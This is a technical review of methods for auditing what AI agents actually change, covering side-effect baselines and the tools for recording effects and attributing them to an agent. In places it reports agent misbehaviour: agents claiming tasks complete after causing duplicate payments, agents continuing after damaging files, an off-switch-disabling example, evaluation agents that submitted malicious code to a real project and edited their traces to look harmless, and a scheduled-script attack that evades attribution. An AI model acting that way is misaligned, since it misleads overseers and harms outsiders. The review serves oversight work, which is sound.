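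They tested the design on three scenarios, each with an acceptable and an unacceptable version. Static analysis alone blocked all three unacceptable versions, but it also blocked an acceptable one, in which the agent saved a key to a file in the right folder. Static analysis combined with sandboxes got all six right. This shows that the idea works, but six cases chosen by the designers can't establish an error rate.

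The prototype analyzes tools written in Rust, and Adam and colleagues expect Python and JavaScript to be significantly harder. The analyzer cannot analyze shell commands, databases or web services. For a calendar tool, it could find the request to the calendar service but not the emails the service sends, because the code that sends them runs on Google's servers.

### Choosing a baseline

"All other events stay as they are" is still incomplete because other people edit calendars too, and it does not specify what the auditor should compare the calendar with. The baseline is the state against which an auditor counts changes. The most careful work on choosing one comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward.

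Krakovna and colleagues wanted agents to avoid side effects without a list of everything to avoid. At each step t, their agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

The first term is the reward for the task, given the state s_t and the action a_t. The second is a penalty, where d measures how far the resulting state s_{t+1} is from the baseline state s'_{t+1}, and β sets the penalty's weight. Several baselines were tested in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated worlds made of squares.

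The **starting-state baseline** is the state when the agent began, so every change since then counts against the agent, whoever caused it. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person, who eats it. Because the sushi's disappearance is an irreversible departure from the starting state, agents with the more refined penalties learned to take the sushi off the belt, even though they could have reached their goal just as quickly without interfering.

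The **inaction baseline** is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline can reward an agent for undoing its own good work. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the rescued vase counts as a deviation while it is intact. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt.

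The **stepwise inaction baseline** is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced it to remove the incentive to put the vase back on the belt. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, so it gains nothing by reversing the action later. However, simply comparing the actual state with the baseline after each step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, the agent's last action is a different one, so the vase is broken in the baseline too.

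The remedy is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. The penalty compares the two futures, which differ because the vase breaks in only one of them.

Doing nothing can be a harmful default, though. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car when that is compared with the crash.

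### Measuring the distance from the baseline

A measure that only asks whether the baseline state can still be reached gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Here S is the set of all possible states. In the simplest version, R(x;s) is 1 if the agent can get from state x to state s and 0 if it can't. The formula gives the share of states that the agent could have reached from the baseline but can no longer reach.

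Two vases, each either intact or broken, have four possible states. All four are reachable from the baseline, where both vases are intact. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75.

Turner and colleagues measure lost or gained ability to achieve goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

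$$\sum_i \big|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Each R_i is an auxiliary goal, Q is the value the agent could still achieve for that goal, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. The goals can be randomly generated. In one test environment, five such goals were enough to prevent the side effect, because an action that ruins one goal tends to affect many others.

Their off-switch test shows how much a one-step comparison can underestimate a delayed effect. The agent will be shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If the only auxiliary goal is staying on, and the first step is worth 1 and each later step 0.996 times the one before, then staying on forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Disabling the switch immediately secures all 250. An agent that waits one step can still disable it on the next, which is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling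 the switch prevents the shutdown. The version without rollouts failed this test.

These formulas steer an agent while it learns or plans. Exact relative reachability is impractical beyond gridworlds because it compares every pair of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts the penalty's weight during operation, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The baselines are more directly useful for an audit than the formulas.

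### One calendar under each baseline

Suppose the organizer's team shares a calendar, and her agent starts work at 9:00 on Tuesday morning. Its only task is to move the review.

- At 9:01, a colleague cancels a lunch and adds two interviews.
- At 9:02, the agent moves the review to Friday at 2 p.m.
- At 9:03, the agent deletes another team's tentative booking for the same hour.
- At 9:04, the colleague notices the review's new time and moves one of her own calls out of the way.
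- At 6 p.m., a program that resolves double-booked rooms cancels a training session, because the review now occupies its room.

The auditor counts each event that differs from the baseline as one change and leaves out the review, since its move was required.

| Baseline | Unexpected changes at 9:05 a.m. | Unexpected changes at 6:05 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 5 | 6 |
| Inaction | 2 | 3 |
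| Stepwise inaction, compared right after each call | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with the room program simulated to 6 p.m. | 2 | 2 |

With the starting-state baseline, the auditor wrongly blames the agent for the lunch and both interviews. The inaction baseline leaves them out because the colleague would have made those changes anyway. It includes the deleted booking, the colleague's call and, by evening, the training session.

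The simple stepwise comparison finds only the deleted booking. It misses the training session because the agent makes no call at 6 p.m. Simulating the room program finds the session too, and the count would rise to 3 if the simulation also predicted the colleague's reaction. Whether her call should count depends on the purpose of the audit. It is part of the trouble that moving the review caused the team, but she made that decision herself.

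The problem with the rescued vase can also arise in the same calendar. Suppose a room booking will expire at noon and the organizer asks the agent to renew it. If the agent does, the renewed booking counts at 12:05 as one change from the inaction baseline, in which the booking has expired. If the agent then reports success and cancels the booking, the count falls to zero. A written expectation prevents this mistake if the auditor separately checks at the end that the required booking exists.

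The calendar without the agent is hypothetical, so nobody can look it up. Krakovna and colleagues had a perfect simulator of their gridworlds, but an auditor has no such simulator for a real calendar. The auditor can instead save a copy of the calendar at 9:00, compare it with the later calendar, and subtract the changes that the edit history attributes to other people. Changes by automatic programs should not be subtracted in the same way, because the history would attribute the training session's cancellation to the room program, even though the program canceled it because of the agent's move. The statement of expected effects should therefore name the baseline, specify how to treat changes by other people and by programs, and set the times of comparison, including one after the evening programs have run.

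## Recording changes in systems the auditor controls

To use a statement of expected effects, an auditor needs an effect record, which shows what changed and comes from the affected system rather than the agent. An organization that runs its own database, or the computer the agent works on, can get this record in several ways. The simplest is to run one query after the action, while others change how the database or operating system handles every write.

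In Zhang and colleagues' invoice example, an agent changes invoice 4711 from pending to paid, and a database trigger adds an unapproved notification. Only some methods of recording changes would show the auditor that notification.

### The observation boundary

Every method has an observation boundary, the set of systems and channels in which the auditor can detect changes. If a comparison covers only the invoice table, it will show only the one expected change. That is good evidence about the invoice table but none about the notification table, the mail server or the files on disk.

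*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) tests agents on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and compares all of a replica's tables before and after each task. The replicas do not have to reproduce internal side effects such as notifications. If an agent moved the organizer's project review in such a replica, the comparison could show the new time and no email to the client. The comparison would be correct for the replica, but an auditor could not conclude from it that the real calendar sends no email.

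People who review a coding agent's work with Git, the standard version control program, can similarly miss some of its changes. A Git diff lists the changed lines in files that Git tracks, but not changes to databases, caches or running services. *Returning to Development States* (2026) tested the effect of this omission by restarting agents from saved progress on a task that involved a warehouse database. Agents that started from a full snapshot of the machine succeeded in 4 of 5 runs, while those that started from the Git diff or from scratch never succeeded.

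A limited boundary is less dangerous if the software reports when an action crosses it. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that keeps an agent's local changes in a temporary copy until someone commits them. If a tool uses a channel whose changes Cordon cannot hold back, Cordon either blocks the tool or records that the action crossed the boundary.

### Reading the result back

Read-back means querying a system after an action to see whether the intended change is there. For example, the auditor queries the database for the status of invoice 4711.

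Checking the actual state catches changes that failed despite a successful response, and changes that succeeded despite an error. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) tested both situations in 144 matched pairs of runs. The check reduced agents' incorrect final claims by 0.28 on the paper's pooled score, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.38. The benefit varied by model, and a GPT model gained nothing, apparently because it already avoided claiming success when it was unsure.

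Read-back takes little effort, but it misses everything the auditor does not query, such as the notification. Checking only part of the result can also make a partial success look complete. If an agent is supposed to import 200 customers and the auditor looks up only the first, an import that stopped halfway will pass.

Querying a system to check an agent's change can also produce false alarms. Many databases keep several copies of their data, and these copies can lag behind (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026, *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*). An auditor who queries a lagging copy will find an updated invoice still marked as pending, and an agent that gets the same answer may repeat the update. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) therefore allows a check to return true, false or "unknown", and suggests repeating the query until the system settles.

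### Comparing snapshots

A snapshot comparison saves the state before and after an action and lists every difference. Agent-Diff sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. The modified rows are

$$\Delta_{\text{mod}}=\{(x,x') : x.\mathrm{pk}=x'.\mathrm{pk}\ \wedge\ x\neq x'\}.$$

Here x is a row before the task, x′ is a row after it, and pk is the primary key, the value that uniquely identifies a row. In the invoice example, the list of modified rows contains invoice 4711, and the list of added rows contains the notification if the auditor included the notification table.

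Timestamps are the main source of noise, because updating a row often also changes a field such as updated_at. In Agent-Diff, each task's author lists the fields to ignore, and any other unexplained change fails the task. But an auditor who ignores a "last contacted" date because the software updates it constantly will miss cases where an agent contacted the wrong customer.

Snapshots also miss changes that are reversed before the next snapshot. Suppose the agent marks the invoice as paid, notices a mistake, and sets it back to pending. The invoice is pending in both snapshots, so comparing them shows no change. But another program may have read the "paid" status and released an order.

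The computing resources needed to record changes depend on how much data the auditor has to copy or read. The database prototype by Zhang and colleagues reads 11 to 13 tables before and after each task, including tables that the task should not touch. *Git4Data* (2026) builds version control into the database, which makes such comparisons more convenient. A user can query a table as it stood at an earlier moment, even if nobody saved a snapshot then, and a single command lists the rows that differ between two snapshots.

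### Change logs and audit triggers

An auditor needs a record of each write to catch a change that someone later reversed. Many databases already keep a log of changes for crash recovery. An auditor can also add audit triggers, which add a row to a separate table whenever data changes. An audit trigger fires no matter what makes the change, so it also records writes by other triggers. With audit triggers on the invoice and notification tables, the log for invoice 4711 would show that the invoice was updated and the notification was inserted.

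In *Copy-on-Write Scoring*, Roy and Hölzel (2026) use triggers to redirect an agent's writes to a separate table. The agent sees its changes merged with the real data, which stays unchanged. They tried this on Plane, an open-source project management application. In one workflow, which a reference run completed with five modifying calls, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 47 extra rows, and in another it wrote 44. The extra rows included label and assignee changes that were not part of the task. Roy and Hölzel warn that such changes are easy to miss because an agent can make them while still fulfilling the request.

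The implementation added about 790 lines of code to Plane, of which about 250 were for the mechanism itself. The method records only writes, so an agent that reads confidential salaries and repeats them in a chat leaves no record in these tables.

Redirecting writes can also hide the effect the auditor is looking for. In the invoice example, a redirected update would never reach the real invoice table, so the trigger on that table might not fire. The notification would then appear only when someone applied the changes to the real table. Roy and Hölzel leave complex arrangements of triggers to future work.

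A missing audit trigger is hard to notice because it causes no error. A table without a trigger never appears in the log, so the log doesn't distinguish it from a table that nobody changed.

### Tracing files and processes

Agents that run shell commands can change any file their user's account can change, and a database log doesn't record these changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compiles 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the cases where the harm's location was known, 42% involved files outside the project. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

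Common tools record an agent's file changes poorly. Git misses files outside the project and files the user has told it to ignore, and an agent can delete Git's history. File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can snapshot whole folders, but the snapshots mix the agent's changes with those of every other program.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that sits between the agent and the real files. It holds back all changes until the user commits them, and by default it takes a snapshot after each command. The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. With a list of changed files after each command, the agent noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. It accepted the changes in the other 3. In one, it saw that a deployment script had deleted the source folder, but took this for normal behavior.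 The record there was complete, but the agent had no written expectation to compare it with.

YoloFS read and wrote files at nearly the same speed as an ordinary file system. In a test that built the Linux kernel, it needed 3.5 extra seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. It covers only files, so an auditor would need another method to record an email or a change in a remote database.

Operating-system tracing covers more channels, because programs go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start other programs, open files and use the network. A Linux technology called eBPF can run small monitoring programs inside the kernel. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record an agent's system activity together with its messages to and from the language model, which slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026)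 tracks only processes and regular files, with an overhead of 0.2% to 3.5%.

These traces are long and hard to interpret. A single simulated attack produced 521 events, which AgentSight merged into 37. Six coding agents working together produced 3,153 events even after merging. Low-level events also lack business meaning. A trace might contain a network message to the database server, but an auditor could not tell from that event alone that invoice 4711 had been marked as paid. The notification would be even harder to find, because the trigger runs inside the database.

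### Dry runs

Some tools have a preview mode for dry runs like those EffectGuard does before asking for approval. Tools without one can be simulated instead. In *Gecko* (2026), a language model maintains a simulated system state and updates it after each simulated tool call.

If the tool's developer has built a preview, dry runs catch wrong targets and unexpectedly large changes with an extra call. They miss any effect that the preview or simulation leaves out. For example, a simulation based on an invoice tool's description would mark the invoice as paid, but would probably omit a notification that the description doesn't mention. Because the preview can look correct even when the real call has unexpected effects, an auditor still has to compare it with a record of the actual changes.

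### Attributing changes when others are writing

A list of changes doesn't show which ones the agent caused. In a test on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues changed an issue's title without the agent's knowledge. Reading the issue back revealed the mismatch in all 40 runs, but not who had caused it.

The simplest solution is to give each agent data that nothing else can change. Agent-Diff gives each run its own area of the database, so any difference must come from the agent. Git4Data can give each agent its own branch, a copy of a table that the agent can change independently, but somebody then has to merge the copies. According to *CoAgent* (2026), a language model that reviews merged code usually cannot reconstruct why each agent made its changes.

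Agents can also share a system if each may write only to its own part of it. It is then clear which agent made each write, but not always what caused a problem. In CoAgent's example, one agent is repairing a service called geo while another sets up a test version that should match it. The second agent reads geo's settings during the repair and copies a value that the first agent then changes, so the test version doesn't match geo.

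In a database that many programs share, tags are more practical. Roy and Hölzel's application attaches a session ID and an operation ID to each of the agent's writes. This works only if the application passes the IDs along with every write. Giving the agent its own database account also helps, because an auditor often can't tell an agent's edits from its user's if they share an account.

On an ordinary computer, AgentSight attributes an event to an agent in three ways. It checks whether the agent's process started the program responsible, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of a model response, and whether file names or commands in the response match the event. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an attack that defeats all three checks. An agent writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The system's scheduler then starts the script as a new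 process, long after the agent has exited.

AgentLoupe instead attaches a label to each file the agent writes, and a process that opens or runs the file inherits the label. In a test of this attack, it traced the later network connection to the model interaction that had produced the script. It slowed the agent's tasks by up to 8%.

Labels can spread too far. If a backup program reads one labeled file, it may pass the label on to everything it writes, giving the auditor an implausibly long list of effects. If a label gets lost, the auditor will find an event with no apparent origin. AgentLoupe has rules to limit the spread, but Bao and colleagues have tested it only in two case studies and have not measured how often it makes either mistake.

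### Holding a change open for inspection

A database can group changes into a transaction. The changes stay provisional until the program either commits the transaction, which makes them permanent, or rolls it back, which undoes them. An auditor can inspect the changes before either happens. The database runs the real update and triggers, unlike a dry run that only simulates a call.

EffectMatch, the system built by Zhang and colleagues, combines an open transaction with snapshots, audit triggers and locks. Before execution, the application that requested the task specifies the approved outcome A, the changes that it accepts:

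$$A=\{\{\text{invoice}[4711].\text{status}:\text{pending}\to\text{paid}\}\}$$

The double braces indicate a multiset, a collection in which order does not matter but repetition does. The observed outcome E lists the changes that the action actually produced, in the same format:

$$E=A\uplus\{\{\text{insert notification}(4711)\}\}$$

The symbol ⊎ combines two multisets and keeps duplicates, so a trigger that inserted two notifications would add two entries.

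Comparing A and E makes sense only if E is complete. EffectMatch uses a profile p, a registered description of the database that fixes the observation boundary and the level of detail. E is complete if it contains every change that the action produced within that boundary, at that level of detail, and if the evidence ties each change to this action. There are three possible verdicts:

$$\text{verdict}=\begin{cases}\text{exact} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E=A\\ \text{diverged} & \text{if } E \text{ is complete and } E\neq A\\ \text{indeterminate} & \text{if completeness is not established}\end{cases}$$

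The indeterminate verdict keeps EffectMatch from counting missing evidence in the agent's favor. If the audit records for the notification table were unavailable, the verdict would be indeterminate rather than exact, even though the remaining records would match A perfectly.

Statistics should also account for indeterminate verdicts. *AZOWL AgentOps* (2026) reports the share of unknown outcomes and a range for the rate of harm, counting every unknown first as harmless and then as harmful. If an auditor checked 100 tasks, found duplicate payments in 3 and could not determine the outcome of 10 others, the range would be 3% to 13%.

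For invoice 4711, EffectMatch proceeds as follows:

1. The application approves A. The agent supplies neither A nor E, since it would then be vouching for itself.
2. EffectMatch checks that the approval fits the current state of the task and marks it as used, so that a retry cannot use it again.
3. It checks every route by which the agent's database account could cause a lasting change. Each route must be either observed or blocked. The invoice table, the notification table and the trigger between them are all observed.
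4. It locks the registered tables and runs the update in an open transaction. It also forces any triggers that the database would have postponed until the commit to run immediately.
5. The audit records contain one update to the invoice table and one insertion into the notification table. A contains only the update, so the verdict is diverged.
6. EffectMatch rolls back both changes and saves the rejection. Later jobs, such as reconciling the accounts, check this record and do not start.

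The invoice is still pending at the end, although marking it as paid was correct. The company has to decide whether to accept the notification as part of A or remove the trigger.

This example compares only the number of writes of each kind to each table, so two imports of 200 customers look identical even if a customer's name is wrong in one of them. The profiles for the main database tests therefore also compare values.

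### How EffectMatch performed

Zhang and colleagues first tested EffectMatch on twelve public tasks in shopping, customer support and travel. For each task, they worked out the expected outcome in advance from the request, the initial data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel everything that has not shipped. The agent was expected to cancel a phone case, refund 35 through the original payment methods, and leave the delivered phone alone. When the researchers changed the refund to 36, EffectMatch rejected the result.

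EffectMatch was tested with four kinds of fault: leaving out a write, repeating one, altering a value, and changing an unrelated field. This gave 48 combinations of task and fault. In nine of them, repeating the write made no difference to the final state, so 39 had a wrong outcome. EffectMatch rejected all 39 in each of three repetitions and saved the result of every run without a fault. A simpler workflow, which discards the changes whenever a tool reports an error, accepted all the wrong outcomes. It also blocked 12 runs in which the repeated write had been harmless.

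The larger test covered 206 tasks, with three runs for each task and condition.

| Method | Correct final states in 618 runs without faults | Wrong results saved after an omitted write | Wrong results saved after a repeated write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 618 | 354 | 138 |
| Discard on tool error | 597 | 138 | 138 |
| EffectMatch | 618 | 0 | 0 |

This test used the saved result of an earlier correct run as the expected outcome. The test is therefore evidence that the comparison works, but not that anyone could write correct expectations for 206 tasks. A company would rarely know the correct outcome before its agent starts.

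Three database tasks tested hidden writes by using triggers to add a write, remove a row or alter a value while the agent's command stayed the same. A rule that checked the text of the command let all 27 faulty runs through, while EffectMatch stopped all 27. In a related test, GPT-5.6 Sol judged 38 pairs of actions that looked identical before execution, but one action in each pair had a hidden effect. It approved both actions in 8 pairs, which let the hidden effect through, and withheld approval from both in the other 30, which blocked the harmless action. Checking after execution distinguished the two actions in all 38 pairs.

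The researchers also removed parts of EffectMatch one at a time. Without the comparison, it committed every wrong result in the three database tasks and the twelve business tasks. When the extra write was left out of E, EffectMatch also committed the wrong result in all 20 runs of another test, even though the comparison still worked. Without the rule that each approval works only once, a replayed request caused a duplicate effect in all 20 runs.

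All these faults were artificial. In 108 runs with live agents on six tasks, the agents reached the correct state every time, so EffectMatch had no natural mistakes to catch. EffectMatch initially failed to save the correct result in 3 of the 54 runs that used it, but succeeded when the researchers fixed how a task ends and repeated those runs. The tests are strong evidence that EffectMatch catches mismatches inside its boundary, but they can't show how often working agents produce them.

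### What EffectMatch costs and where it stops

EffectMatch added a median of about 1 millisecond to simulated business tasks that took less than a millisecond without it. Checking the routes out of the database raised the median time for a small database operation from 13 to 29 milliseconds. Both delays are short compared with the seconds a language model often needs to respond. The locks may cause more delay in a busy database, because other programs cannot change the locked tables until EffectMatch commits or rolls back. Those programs could wait for minutes if a person had to inspect each transaction.

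EffectMatch's most serious limitation is that it certifies only a restricted configuration of the PostgreSQL database. Administrators must register the tables, triggers, functions and permissions in advance and keep them stable while an action runs. The company must also restrict network access by other means. EffectMatch refuses to start if the agent's account can reach an unregistered function, an unsupported extension or another database that it cannot observe or block. Detecting an unregistered outlet therefore produces a refusal, which is inconvenient but safer than an empty difference. The researchers tested five classes of outlet and do not claim that the list is exhaustive.

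These requirements exclude much ordinary database work. The three database tasks came from a public collection of 21, and the prototype does not support the other 18. For example, ten need additional support for setup, sequencing or business rules, and five require the agent to create functions, triggers or access policies.

Rolling back a PostgreSQL transaction does not return the numbers it has taken from a sequence, the counter that often supplies new IDs, so a rejected action can leave a gap in the numbering. The record also covers only changes in the database. If an approved update goes through and a separate program later reads the "paid" status and emails the supplier, that email will not be in E.

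## Checking effects in systems run by others

An auditor who runs a database can save snapshots, add triggers and hold a transaction open. None of this is possible when an agent charges a card through a payment company or emails a client, because the changes happen in systems that other people run. The auditor has only the information those people provide, which may be a one-line response. If that response is lost, the auditor doesn't know whether anything changed.

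### How a lost response charges a customer twice

Suppose a gym's agent has to charge a customer 60 euros for March.

1. The agent sends the request to a payment company.
2. The company accepts the request and charges the card.
3. The connection drops before the response arrives, and after 30 seconds the agent gets a timeout error.
4. The agent sends the same request again. The company treats it as a new purchase, since customers do sometimes buy the same thing twice.
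5. The company charges the card again, and this time the response arrives. The agent tells the gym that the customer has paid 60 euros.

The customer has paid 120 euros. The tool trace contains one error and one success, and it would look the same if the first request had never reached the company.

Retrying is not the only risky choice. Trofimov and Novikov catalog eight ways in which retries, partial failures and other agents can leave the outside world in the wrong state, and several of them start with an unknown outcome like this one. After the timeout, the agent has four obvious options:

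| The agent's next step | If the first charge went through | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Charge again | The customer pays twice | The customer pays once, as intended |
| Assume success | The customer has paid once, as intended | The fee is never paid |
| Issue a refund | The charge is undone | The customer gets 60 euros they never paid |
| Give up and report failure | The charge stands, but the gym thinks it failed | Nothing changed, as reported |

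Each option goes wrong in one of the two cases, and the agent can't tell which case it is in. Databases that share a transaction run a recovery protocol to resolve this uncertainty. An outside service usually runs no such protocol with the agent, so the outcome stays unknown unless the service offers a way to resolve it, such as a status query. The Model Context Protocol has an experimental feature that gives the caller a handle for checking a call's status later, but Trofimov and Novikov point out that the message containing the handle can also get lost.

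Partial failures cause similar trouble when a task spans several services. If an agent crashes after making an irreversible change in one service and before making a second one in another, it may be unable to finish the job or undo it. Undoing a step can also invalidate a later one. In one example, an agent reserves a room, another branch of the same work sends invitations that name the room, and the agent then cancels the reservation. The reservation system correctly shows the cancellation, but the guests' invitations still name that room.

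### How often agents duplicate an action

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how agents handle these faults. The test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment. It deliberately causes faults and keeps its own ledger of every action it executes, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later. The table gives the results for the six strongest of the nine models.

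| What happened to the request | What the agent received | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service executed it, but the response got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service executed it but reported a server error | Error | 8% |
| The service executed it 90 seconds later | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, agents usually look up the service's records, find the charge and stop. In the third case, they also look up the records, but the charge isn't there yet, so they conclude that the request failed and send another. The service then executes both requests.

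Kovalenko and Redchych summarize the last two rows by saying that agents repeat a write in 56–74% of such episodes. This is slightly misleading, because in the last row the agent may send only one request and get a normal success message. The network causes the duplicate, and nothing the agent does after the response can prevent it.

All 123 agents that waited at least a minute after a pending request before retrying caused a duplicate. Almost all were using records that update with a delay. They allowed for that delay, but counted it from the timeout rather than from when the service would execute the request, which was unknown.

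Li proves that this problem has no general solution that relies on checking alone. Suppose a request without any protection against repetition times out, and the agent's strategy always completes the task within time T if the service never executes the request. The service's records lag by λ. If the service does execute the request after a delay δ, a duplicate is certain whenever

$$\delta > T+\lambda.$$

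A pending request and a lost one look identical until the pending one takes effect, so an agent that would retry after a lost request also retries after a pending one. For example, with T at 10 minutes and λ at 2 minutes, any request that executes more than 12 minutes after the timeout produces a duplicate.

Waiting works if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When the delay was always 90 seconds, software that waited 120 seconds plus the records' lag before checking got the right number of effects in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours, software that waited an hour got the right number in only 84% of episodes, and the average episode took 50 minutes.

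A lookup that misses pending actions can be worse than no lookup. The strongest models duplicated 28% of unprotected writes when they could consult up-to-date records, but only 13% when they had no records. Without records, they usually asked a human operator. However, the simulated operator could see what had happened, while a real one at the gym would have to phone the payment company to find out.

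These rates apply only after a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often agents duplicate payments in ordinary work. The agents' instructions were also unusually clear, because each task ended with a sentence asking them to do everything exactly once. When Li removed that sentence, duplicates after pending requests rose from 58% to 71% among the six models tested.

An auditor can't rely on the agent to report duplicate effects. In 90% of the main experiment's episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, and in 80% it also listed nothing as uncertain. The tool trace can also be incomplete, because some client software retries failed requests without including the retries in the model's input. In Li's tests, hidden retries cut the share of episodes with the right number of effects from 72% to 50%.

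### What idempotency keys change

An idempotency key is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses whenever it retries the same action. The gym's agent could use a code for this customer's March fee as the key. The payment company stores the code with the result of the charge. If a second request arrives with the same code, the company returns the stored result instead of charging the card again. This works even if the first request is still pending, because whichever request executes second has no effect.

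When Li let every write in LIMBO accept a key, the overall duplicate rate for four models fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% after pending requests and from 74% to 7% after double deliveries. Agents attached keys in 98% of episodes without any extra software.

The remaining duplicates mostly came from agents that used keys inconsistently. Agents reused the original key in 432 retries of pending requests, and none of these caused a duplicate. In 56 other retries, the first request had no key, and 68% of these retries caused a duplicate. In the last two, the agent made up a new key, for instance by adding "retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused a duplicate. It seems safer for the surrounding software to assign the key once and keep it fixed.

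How the key is computed and how long it is stored also matter. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* computes it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time period. If the periods are clock hours, a request at 9:59 and its retry at 10:01 get different keys, so the customer can still pay twice. If someone wants two identical purchases within the same hour, they get the same key and the second never happens. Services may also delete keys after a while. The design in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) stores them for 24 hours by default, so an agent that resumes a failed job after the weekend could repeat a charge from Friday.

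The main obstacle is that the service has to support keys. In LIMBO's standard version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that are unsafe to repeat accept one, and Li suspects that many real services support them even less often.

Keys also don't show an auditor what happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software just after an action had taken effect but before the software could record it. With keys and a local log, the software produced no duplicates in 100 such cases, but it could not establish the outcome in any of them. To do that, it had to compare its log with the records of the system it had changed, a step known as reconciliation. With all safeguards, including reconciliation, the software recovered in all 300 trials in Xu's recovery comparison.

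The full version was also slower, handling about one-seventh as many actions per second as a version without safeguards. When Xu kept it from saving its own evidence, 75 of 100 outcomes stayed unresolved. The test used a target system built for the study, with complete records that the software could query, whereas a payment company may offer much less information.

### What each kind of outside evidence can prove

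The observation boundary can extend into someone else's system only as far as that system's operator, its users or its public pages allow. Five kinds of evidence are feasible:

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt from the service | The service accepted or completed this request | Whether it also executed another request, or reversed this one later |
| Query to the service's records | The records contained this entry at the time of the query | Whether a missing entry is late, pending or truly absent |
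| Log of outgoing traffic | Data left for a certain address at a certain time | What the receiving system did with it |
| Confirmation from a recipient | The message or charge arrived, and perhaps what the person did next | Effects on anyone who was not asked or did not notice |
| Search for public traces | Certain content was on a public page | Who put it there, and what was deleted or never public |

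The receipt for the gym's payment is genuine but misleading, because it covers only the second charge. Looking up the ID on the receipt would also find only that charge. The auditor should instead ask the payment company for all charges to this customer in March, which would show both.

The traffic log would contain two requests, but the company may have executed only one. If the network had delivered a single request twice, the log would contain one request and the customer would still have paid 120 euros. The customer's card statement shows how much they actually paid, but it can take days for someone to read it.

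Recipients are sometimes the only source for what happened after an agent acted. Trofimov and Novikov describe a supplier who acts on an offer that an agent later withdraws. Even if the withdrawal works, the supplier may already have ordered materials, for example, and only the supplier can report that.

### Effects that a traffic monitor revealed

Several incidents in 2026 show how such evidence works when agents affect outsiders nobody expected them to contact. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered one of these incidents within days. It had given agents a security challenge on simulated networks, with internet access to download tools. The evaluation OpenAI (2026) describes began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system.

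The alert showed only that data had left. Staff reviewed the agent's activity and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. It then searched the transcripts of all 122 runs with software and had experts read them. This uncovered 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. Two of the 19 involved an OpenAI model, and the company learned of them from AISI on August 3.

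People outside AISI had noticed parts of this too. A maintainer of the open-source project refused the code, and a member of the public who found it suspicious opened it only in an isolated environment. Neither could have known about the other runs. Public traces were also unreliable, because the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it. AISI reports no evidence of resulting harm, which is reassuring but doesn't show that no harm occurred.

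### Effects that stayed in the records for months

Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers, invented a company for agents to attack in a simulation. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the invented name unintentionally matched a real internet domain. The test environment had internet access it should not have had, and in a small fraction of runs the agents attacked the real website at that domain.

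According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 past runs on July 23, after OpenAI had disclosed a different incident. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving real organizations, including the one with the matching name. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. An auditor who relied on complaints would have missed these effects.

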